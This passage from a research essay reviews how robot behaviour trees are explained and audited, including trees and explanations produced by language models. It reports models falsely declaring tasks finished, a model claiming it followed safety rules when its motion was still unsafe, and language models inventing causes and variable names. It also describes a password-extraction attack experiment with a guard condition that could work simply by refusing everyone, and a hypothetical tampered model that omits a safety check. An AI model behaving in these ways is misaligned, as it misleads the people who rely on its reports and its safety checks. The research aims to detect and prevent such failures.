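This algorithm would give a misleading answer for the bread tree. During an ordinary trip to the pantry, the nearest fallback is the one whose first child, HoldingBread?, has failed, so the robot would report a failure although nothing had gone wrong. In a "Make sure X" subtree, a failed condition is the normal reason to act, but the algorithm treats it as a fault. Love and colleagues describe a later extension of the method to backward-chained trees, which have this pattern throughout.

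The answers also depend on when somebody asks, because the algorithms start from the node running at that moment and don't use a stored log. For past events, *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes a system that replays what the robot did. The researchers chose replay because words alone may not convey what happened to objects that are no longer there.

Knowing which action failed may not be enough to fix it. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, give the example of a robot that can't pick up a screw. If the screw is out of reach, a person should move the container, but if something is blocking the camera, moving the container won't help. They added leaves called assumption checkers, which test things like whether the camera is still updating. When a check fails, the robot names the problem before it attempts the action.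 In an online study, 186 people watched videos of the robot and rated these explanations as more understandable and better timed than explanations given after the failure. The ratings don't show whether people could then fix the problem. The extra leaves more clearly help an investigator, because a tick log can show a cause only if some leaf tested for it.

### What would have had to differ

The simulated taxi takes a longer route to avoid a toll. If a passenger asks why it is moving right, it answers that it is navigating to the passenger, which would also be true on the shorter route. The passenger probably wants to know why it chose the longer route.

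Love and colleagues' method answers questions of this form, "Why A and not B?", where A happened and B didn't. It uses a causal model, a network of variables in which each is calculated from the ones that influence it. For every node $i$, the model has a variable $E_i$ for whether the node got a tick and another, $r_i$, for what it returned. Actions also have a variable for the command they chose. If $p$ is the node's parent and $j$ is the sibling immediately to its left, then

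$$E_i = \begin{cases} E_p & \text{if } i \text{ is the first child} \\ (r_j = \text{success}) & \text{if } i \text{ comes later and } p \text{ is a sequence} \\ (r_j = \text{failure}) & \text{if } i \text{ comes later and } p \text{ is a fallback.} \end{cases}$$

The investigator of the two loaves followed these rules by hand. A program can build this part of the model from the tree alone. An engineer has to supply the rest, namely which variables each leaf reads and writes and how those variables affect each other. When a variable changes during a tick, the model adds a new copy of it, so that causes always come before effects.

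To answer a question, the program then:

1. loads the values from the log up to the moment in question;
2. keeps only the variables that could have influenced the result;
3. changes one of them, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether B now happens;
4. tries changing two variables together if no single change works, then three, up to a set limit.

Each change that produces B is an explanation. In the original bread example, the battery drops to 19% at tick 3 and the robot breaks off to charge. If the owner asks why it didn't carry on placing the loaf, the answers include:

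| What happened | What would have had to differ |
|---|---|
| The battery was at 19% | At 20% or more, the battery check would have succeeded and the robot would have kept placing the loaf |
| Charge! returned running | If it had returned success, the tick would have moved on to the bread subtree |

The owner needs the first answer. The second is also correct, but it mainly interests a programmer. The owner can then ask why the battery was at 19%, which moves the search to the previous tick. Repeating the question leads back through the trip to the pantry, but only if the engineer's model includes the fact that driving uses power.

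The method also assumes that every leaf gives the same result in the same circumstances, which isn't true of a leaf that controls a gripper that sometimes slips. It covers only sequences and fallbacks, and its rule for first children doesn't fit nodes with memory. It would therefore need changes before it could explain why the robot's battery ran out, which happened because the root was a plain `Sequence`.

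To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a simulation twice, changing one variable at the start of the second run. They found the first point at which the two runs differed and had the program explain the difference. The program passed if its explanations included the variable they had changed.

| Test | Runs that differed | Cause found | Average number of explanations | Slowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
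| Random trees with 2 to 8 leaves | 687 | 687 | 3.7 | 0.4 s |
| Memory game with a simulated person, 33-node tree | 196 | 196 | 9.7 | 1.3 s |

A perfect score is not very surprising, because undoing the change restores the original behaviour and the program tries every single change before it tries pairs. The causal model also matched the rules of the simulation. The results show that the search works and is fast when the model is right, but a real kitchen is harder to model. Even when the explanations are correct, there can be too many to be useful, as with one question in the memory game that produced 37.

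### Explanations that a language model writes

A language model can accept a question in any wording and answer in fluent English. *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, giving the model the text of the tree, its current state and any assumptions that no longer hold. According to Love and colleagues, people in a follow-up study found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones made from fixed templates.

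Language models can also use evidence that a tick log lacks. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) gave GPT-4 a summary of a robot's camera images, sounds and plan, with no behaviour tree. In one case, the robot tried to put a pot on the stove with an empty gripper, and GPT-4 traced this to the robot dropping the pot eight seconds earlier. A tick log might have shown only that a condition such as HoldingPot? failed. In simulation, people judged 88% of the explanations for failed actions correct and informative, and 84% of those for faulty plans. A cause missing from the tick log can therefore be real, but a reader can't tell real causes from invented ones by how they sound.

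*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) presents a single interface for commands and explanations. The design allows for speech, but people typed their commands in the tests. GPT-4o interprets each command and activates the matching part of a ready-made tree. If something fails, GPT-4o turns the robot's error report into an explanation. In tests with a drone and a four-legged robot, the average success rate across 20 combinations of task and robot was 94%. The lowest success rates, 80%, were for movement commands, where the robot used a default speed if the person hadn't given one.

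In one test, somebody told the drone to do a flip while it was on the ground with a low battery. To get full marks, it had to refuse and give both reasons, which it did in all ten runs. But the 94% figure mostly measures whether the robot understood and carried out commands, not how often its explanations matched what had happened.

### Testing for invented causes

When a program computes an explanation from the tree and its log, the explanation can name only nodes and variables in the causal model and give only their logged values. Anyone can check it by changing the stated cause and rerunning the tree. An explanation that a language model writes itself isn't limited to what is in the causal model and the log, and a language model's description of its own reasoning is similarly unrestricted.

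Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, measured how often this leads to false statements. They set up 20 situations with known causes for a household robot, then asked about each in several ways, for 180 questions in all. They compared three systems, all of which used phi4, a small language model from Microsoft. Three of the researchers marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them:

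| System | Named the true cause | Added something false | True cause and nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| A separate program explains each part of the robot, and a language model combines the results | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| HEXAR picks the one program that fits the question | 97% | 7% | 93% |

In one situation, the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables driving. The second system gave this reason, but added that the robot's plan had wrongly left out a trip to the kitchen. The plan was correct, so somebody who believed the explanation would have unplugged the robot and then looked for a fault that didn't exist. The researchers suggest that irrelevant information led the first two systems to add false statements, and that it may also have made the true cause harder for the second to identify.

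HEXAR doesn't use behaviour trees, but the study of counterfactual explanations includes a similar test that does. For the memory game, Love and colleagues gave two language models a description of the tree, the causal relationships, the full log and examples of correct explanations. The models had to name either one reason or several:

| Model | Reasons requested | Found the changed variable | Answers naming a variable that doesn't exist |
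|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | one | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4 | several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | one | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Some of the non-existent variables were real ones with slightly wrong names, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the tree or the log. Even when the models chose a correct variable, they often gave the wrong value for it.

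Both models are small and old, and each had to do everything in response to a single prompt. A current frontier model would probably do far better, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rates. The test is easy to repeat with newer models, and it would be more useful for audits if they wrote ordinary prose, as in the HEXAR study, instead of filling in a fixed format. A checker could then list every cause in the text, look each one up in the log, and rerun the tree without it to see whether the robot's action changes. Any cause that isn't in the log would need support from another record, such as video.

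It is safer to compute the explanation first and use the language model only to improve the wording. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, using facts from an ontology, a formal description of the things a robot knows about and how they are related. The language model made the explanations shorter and clearer, and an automatic score showed that they stayed close to the originals in meaning. Such a score could still miss a serious error, since "the battery was at 91%" is very similar to "the battery was at 19%". For a behaviour tree, a program could also compare every node name and number in the text with the computed explanation.

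The translated question needs checking too. Love and colleagues' method accepts only formal questions, and they suggest using a language model to translate ordinary ones. If the owner asks "Why did you stop?" and the model translates this as "Why did Charge! run?", the program will correctly answer a slightly different question. The owner could notice this only if the robot displayed the translated question next to the answer.

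## What a readable tree does not show

The methods above explain an action after the robot has taken it. Someone who has to approve a tree in advance needs to judge the whole policy, and the argument that they can do so by reading it has four premises:

1. The tree is what runs.
2. A reviewer can work out which leaf runs when.
3. Each leaf does what its name says.
4. The reviewer knows what the robot ought to do, including in cases that the request never mentioned.

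The reviewer can judge the policy if all four hold, but if any one fails, they may read every node correctly and still approve a bad policy.

### Trees that guide a learned policy

The robot's software normally executes the same file that the reviewer reads. But engineers also use behaviour trees to train neural networks, and then the network determines the actions instead of the tree.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree of this kind. In one task, an agent in a grid world must fetch a key from one of six rooms, unlock a door and reach a goal. GPT-5 divided the task into four subtasks. For each one, it wrote a condition that checks whether the subtask is complete and another that checks whether the agent is near the object it needs. It also wrote two masks, which are lists of permitted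 actions. On its way to a door, the agent may only turn or move forward, and once beside it, the agent may only turn or operate the door.

During training, the tree rewards the network when a condition becomes true and penalizes it when the condition becomes false again, for instance because the agent has dropped the key. The tick then returns to the subtask that needs repeating. In the task with six rooms, networks trained this way succeeded at least 80% of the time on average. Without the masks, the average was at most 70%.

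Someone who reads this tree learns what the engineers rewarded, which may differ from what the network learned. The network can still fail in one attempt out of five, and a reader can't tell from the tree which one. A reviewer can be sure that the network won't take an action missing from the mask's list, but only while the mask is switched on. In a task with a robot gripper, some networks without masks did better, apparently because the masks had ruled out a better solution.

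### Leaves that ask a language model

A different difficulty arises when the tree runs but some of its leaves call a language model each time they get a tick. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) presents Dendron, a Python library for building such trees. An action leaf sends text from the blackboard to a model and stores the reply. A condition leaf sends the model a question with a fixed set of answers and takes the most probable one. In a chatbot, for example, a condition can check whether the user is saying goodbye and recognise "peace out!" without anyone having listed that phrase.

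Kelley tested whether a tree could help a model keep a secret. Each of six small models had a password in its instructions and was told not to reveal it. Across 120 attempts to extract the password, the models alone kept it between 23% and 80% of the time. Kelley then put each model behind a condition that checked whether the user wanted the password or the instructions. If so, the tree ticked a leaf for unsafe questions, and otherwise it ticked a leaf that answered normally. The same model handled both the condition and the normal answers, and these trees kept the password at least 95.8% of the time.

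A reader can see from the tree why this works. But the tree looks the same if somebody changes the model inside a leaf. Kelley also tried every tree with the condition model that had done best in a separate test, and one tree's success rate fell from 97.5% to 55.8%. Kelley doesn't know why. The same condition model protected the other trees at least 95.8% of the time, so a fault in the experiment is possible.

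More worryingly for a reviewer, one model was little better than chance at telling attacks from harmless questions, yet the tree that used it in its condition kept the password every time. A condition that treated every question as an attack would produce both results. Such a tree would be useless because it would refuse to help anybody, but the test of the complete trees contained only attacks, so it couldn't have detected this.

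A tree can limit what the model decides, which is the best reply to these cases. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), each node gives the model only the options that make sense at that stage. While the gripper is empty, the model can choose an object and a way to grasp it, but it can't choose to put anything down. A separate program decides whether the stage is complete, whatever the model reports.

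A model with three billion parameters chose correctly in 113 of 120 saved decisions when it had only the current node's options, and in 90 when it had the full list. In complete runs with four objects, it finished 18 out of 30 with the limited options and none with the full list. In a wider set of 120 simulated runs, the model declared eight times that a task was finished, and a separate program blocked seven of these declarations because they were false.

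A reviewer of such a tree can see which choices the model has and what must be true before the robot moves on, but can't reliably predict which choice the model will make. Listing the same options in a different order changed the model's selection in 46 of the 120 saved decisions. Some of the separate program's checks used exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

### Two trees with the same labels

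Large trees and stored variables can make it hard to work out which leaf runs when, and nodes with memory hid a fault in Ingrand's drone. Software can help with all three problems by tracing every tick. But a person or a program can only trace a tick by assuming that each condition tests what its name suggests.

Suppose the bread robot has to swing its arm across the kitchen, and its tree includes this:

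```
ReactiveSequence
├─ PersonClear?
└─ PlaceOnTable!
```

In one house, PersonClear? reads a laser scanner and fails if anybody is within a metre of the arm. In the house next door, the same check always returns success, because a developer wrote a single line of placeholder code while waiting for the scanner to arrive and forgot to replace it.

The two XML files are identical, so a validator accepts both, and a reviewer who reads only the tree must judge them the same. A model checker will also pass both if the engineer who wrote its model assumed that the condition does what its name says. The tick logs match too, until somebody walks up to the table. The faulty condition is arguably worse than none, because a reviewer who saw no check for people might have asked for one.

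To tell the two houses apart, somebody has to read the leaf's code or put a dummy next to the table and see whether the arm stops. Potteiger and colleagues automate part of this. They use a solver, a program that looks for situations in which a logical formula is true. Let $\psi_t$ mean that a subtask's condition is true at step $t$ of a run with $H$ steps. The solver has to find several different runs in which

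$$\neg\psi_0 \land \neg\psi_1 \land \dots \land \neg\psi_{H-1},$$

meaning that the condition is never true. A condition that always succeeds has no such run, so it fails the check. They pair this with a check in the other direction. If $g$ means that the whole task is complete, then every run must satisfy

$$g_{H-1} \rightarrow (\psi_0 \lor \psi_1 \lor \dots \lor \psi_{H-1}),$$

so that no run can finish the task without the condition having been true at some point.

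A related check caught a mistake in GPT-5's condition for "the door is open". The condition became false when the agent stood in the doorway, because the agent hid the door from view. GPT-5 corrected it after receiving the solver's feedback.

The solver works on formulas in a model of the world, so it would detect the forgotten line of code only if an engineer had translated that line into a formula. It wouldn't detect dirt on the scanner's lens. Still, a team that tests PersonClear? properly can reuse the result for every later tree that contains the leaf, as long as nobody changes the code or the scanner.

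### Skills that work some of the time

A leaf can also do what its name says on some attempts and fail on others. Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*, built a tree for a two-armed robot that makes smoothies with replica fruit. Each physical action runs a neural network that learned from human demonstrations. They compared networks with narrow jobs against a single network for all the actions, with ten attempts at each:

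| Action | Networks with narrow jobs | One network for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Insert strawberry | 3 | 0 |
| Insert banana | 6 | 6 |
| Insert kiwi | 6 | 2 |
| Close the blender lid | 7 | 0 |
| Switch the blender on | 10 | 1 |
| Switch the blender off | 10 | 2 |

In a drawing of the tree, the strawberry leaf looks just as dependable as the switch leaf. The tree allows three attempts at each action. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the robot succeeds within three attempts with probability

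$$1 - (1 - p)^3.$$

For a strawberry, this is about 66%. Suzuki and colleagues estimate that the robot would complete the whole recipe about 34% of the time with two strawberries and 6% of the time with six. This is a point in favour of trees, because anyone who has the success rate for each leaf can do the calculation before the robot starts. The rates have to come from tests, though, since the tree doesn't contain them.

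The conditions in this tree can be wrong too. After each action, Google's Gemini uses pictures from before and after to judge whether, for example, the strawberry is in the blender. If it misses a strawberry that is there, the robot wastes an attempt. If it reports one that isn't there, the tree continues as though the step had worked, and Suzuki and colleagues write that the resulting error is "bounded by nothing". They recommend that the condition return failure whenever the model is unsure, but they didn't measure how often the conditions were wrong.

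Ordinary sensors can mislead a reader in the same way. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARK, in which a language model writes the tree and the robot's cameras locate each object when an action needs it. SPARK checks a grasp by measuring the gap between the gripper's fingers, so the check also passes when the gripper is holding the wrong object. If HoldingBread? worked like this, the bread robot could pick up a box of cereal, pass the check and put the cereal on the table.

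### When a coding agent writes the leaves too

When engineers write the leaves, a reviewer can at least ask them what PersonClear? does, but coding agents can now write the leaves together with the tree. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code programmed the humanoid robot Pepper in PLAYFUL, a scripting language whose scripts run as behaviour trees. The agent received the language's documentation, a tutorial and a list of the robot's basic functions, and wrote both the script and the Python code for every leaf.

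It programmed two behaviours. A greeter waves at people and approaches them, and a guardian patrols a spot and politely keeps people away from it. In early trials the programs worked, but the agent tended to put the decisions in the Python code, where somebody reading the script wouldn't see them. An expert therefore wrote a set of guidelines. One states that nobody should need to read the Python to understand the behaviour, and another that safety constraints must be visible in the script. The researchers then counted the pieces of decision logic in each place, for both behaviours together:

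| Where the logic is | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Script: conditions for starting an action | 20 | 16 |
| Script: priorities | 56 | 20 |
| Script: changes of mode | 0 | 4 |
| Python: conditions that affect behaviour | 11 | 24 |
| Python: reading and writing stored values | 8 | 17 |

Berenz and colleagues summarise this as a ratio of script logic to Python logic, which was 4.0 with the guidelines and 1.0 without. The ratio exaggerates the improvement, because all the growth in the script comes from extra priorities. Without those, both versions of the script have 20 pieces of logic. The fall in the Python logic from 41 pieces to 19 is better evidence that the guidelines helped.

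Even so, 11 conditions remained in the Python code, and a count doesn't measure how much each one matters. If one of them determined how close the guardian may get to a person, it would matter more than a dozen priorities for the coloured lights. Both versions worked, so a person watching Pepper might not notice a difference.

Berenz and colleagues write that an expert can easily audit the finished script, but they leave user studies to future work. Their scripts may also be harder to trace than an ordinary tree, because the order of the lines has no meaning in PLAYFUL. When two actions need the robot's head, the one with the higher priority gets it, and the software can recalculate priorities while the robot moves. A reader therefore has to know how each priority depends on the robot's situation.

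A team can have a coding agent write the leaves and still control which ones a tree may use. Grant and colleagues had Claude Code write all of SPARK's skills, reviewed each one before adding it to the collection, and kept the collection fixed during their experiments. The language model that wrote the trees could only choose from that collection. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for a four-legged robot, in which nodes written by a language model enter the library once they pass a validity check. Such a check can confirm that a leaf is well formed, but that does not rule out a PersonClear? condition that always succeeds.

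### What nobody put in the tree

Suppose that every leaf of the bread tree works perfectly, and the owner gets the bread on the table and the charged battery they asked for. The tree still has no node for a mouldy loaf, or for a lit candle where the loaf is about to go. A reviewer can question a wrong condition because its name appears in the tree, but could check all six leaves and never think of the candle. Automatic checks have the same weakness, because somebody has to think of the candle before writing a rule about it.

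Reviewers can reduce the problem by starting from a list of hazards instead of from the tree. For each action, they can ask what must never be true while it runs, and look in the tree for a condition that prevents it. The tree makes the second step quick. PlaceOnTable! runs only if the battery is charged, the bread isn't on the table yet and the robot is holding it. None of these conditions involves anything else on the table, so a reviewer who has thought of the candle can confirm within seconds that the tree ignores it.

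The generating model can also ask about gaps before anyone reviews the tree. In Suzuki and colleagues' system, the model looks for uncertainties in its draft and turns them into questions. It asked an average of 37 questions per tree for the instruction "Make a cocktail". Other language models, each with its own notes on the robot, bartending or everyday matters, answered about ten of these, and people answered the rest. The main danger is that a model will answer a question about the user's preferences and override them without anybody noticing. This didn't happen in the smoothie task, where the three questions that reached a person were the ones about preferences. However, the user is only asked about gaps that the model notices.

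Models also fill gaps in their instructions without user input. Nobody told Pepper's coding agent how to rank charging against Pepper's other jobs, so the agent chose a ranking. An addition like this is easier to review than an omission if it appears in the script.

### How well people check generated programs

Even a reviewer who knows what to look for may not check carefully. Kelley warns of the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people tend to overestimate the intelligence of programs that produce fluent language and then overlook their mistakes. Kelley's warning concerns text, but a tidy tree with sensible names might have a similar effect.

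*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this, but with ordinary robot code instead of behaviour trees. Eighteen people programmed a robot arm by chatting with GPT-4o. They had ten minutes for each of three tasks and could watch a simulation of the result. One group also had five automatic "critics" that checked the simulated movement for collisions, excessive speed, places where the arm could trap a hand, movements that took up too much space, and fast movements with the gripper's fingers pointing forwards. If a critic found a problem, the user could press a button to have the model fix it.

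The researchers scored each program from 0 to 10, with up to two points for each critic:

| Task | Without critics | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5.56 | 6.78 |
| Sorting | 5.44 | 6.67 |
| Preparing breakfast | 3.89 | 5.56 |

The differences for recycling and sorting are statistically significant. People without critics lost more than four points out of ten on every task, even though they could watch the robot move in the simulation. The comparison favours the critics, because the same five checks produced both the feedback and the scores. Some faults were difficult to fix with the commands available, so not every lost point reflects a problem that people failed to notice.

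The interviews reveal at least as much as the scores. One participant said of the automatic fixes, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." Another wasn't bothered about speed because they assumed the robot would normally work behind a barrier. That person understood the warning but may have been wrong about where the robot would be used, which no program or tree could have shown them.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues put the critics' rules in the model's prompt and asked it to check its own work. The model often described how it had followed the rules, for example by reducing the speed, when the resulting motion was still unsafe. Programs checked this way averaged 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 when the critics examined the motion. A leaf called ReduceSpeed! could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it didn't reduce the speed enough.

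A reading test on behaviour trees with planted mistakes would be more direct, and some of those mistakes should be missing conditions.

### Why the model wrote it that way

The bread tree shows why the agent takes an action, such as charging because the battery is below 20%, but not why the generating model chose 20% or put the battery check first. The model may have derived the order from the risk of running out of power or copied it from an example in its prompt.

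Two identical trees with the same leaves behave identically, however the model arrived at them. How it arrived at them matters when it writes its next tree. If the model copied the battery check from an example, it may leave the check out when the example changes, so a reviewer who approves one tree learns little about the model's other trees.

The same model can write very different trees from the same instruction. Suzuki and colleagues generated three trees from the cocktail instruction, with people answering all the questions. They measured how many nodes one would have to add, delete or change to turn one tree into another, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average was 0.80. Some of this variation was deliberate, because they used a setting that makes the model's output more random.

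A reviewer also cannot tell a careless omission from a deliberate one. If somebody had tampered with a model so that it sometimes left out the PersonClear? check, each tree without the check would look the same as one with an accidental omission. The reviewer could repair the tree without knowing the cause, but would need to know the cause to decide whether to trust the rest of the model's work.

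### The cost of arranging fixed skills

A behaviour tree can only arrange skills that the robot already has. Grant and colleagues tested this by restricting SPARK to five basic skills: moving to an object, moving by a set distance, grasping, releasing and waiting. The language model's trees stacked blocks in all ten attempts but failed all 20 attempts to wipe a surface, because wiping requires steady pressure and a path that covers the whole area. *CaP-X* (2026) reports a similar dependence among language models that write ordinary robot code. Across 12 models, success rates fell as the researchers removed human-designed functions.

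The main alternative is an end-to-end policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the best of four end-to-end policies folded a cloth 192 times, while the others did so 30 to 54 times. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra completed none of the five tasks that required continuous contact or carrying a load, including cloth folding. But it succeeded every time at the resistance adjustment task, on which the best end-to-end policy succeeded in only 130 episodes.

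Grant and colleagues compare end-to-end policies directly with trees written by a language model. They used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that takes familiar simulated tasks and moves the objects or changes the task itself:

| System | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| SPARK, using only its own checks | 74.4% |
| MolmoAct2 | 18.6% |
| π0.5 | 12.8% |
| π0 | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 0.0% |

The four systems below SPARK are end-to-end policies, and all succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. Their skills seem tied to where the objects were during training. SPARK keeps the same tree and looks for the objects again.

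The comparison wasn't equal, however, because SPARK also received depth measurements and exact camera positions, and its developers had worked with these settings while designing the rules for finding objects. On two other kinds of change that they hadn't used in designing those rules, SPARK succeeded 69.7% of the time, although in those tests it could also see the benchmark's result after each attempt. Several systems that practise each task first or spend many minutes on each attempt score higher than SPARK, including one at 98.9%. The results show that a tree works well when objects move, but not that its skills are better than learned ones at delicate movements.

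Engineers can combine the two approaches by using a learned policy as a leaf, as in the smoothie robot. A tree with the single leaf PutBreadOnTable! would be very easy to read, but a reviewer would learn nothing from it about the battery. The smoothie robot didn't need such broad leaves, because the networks with narrow tasks performed at least as well as the single network on every action. Suzuki and colleagues think the single network needed many more demonstrations, so the advantage of narrow leaves may shrink as training data grows.
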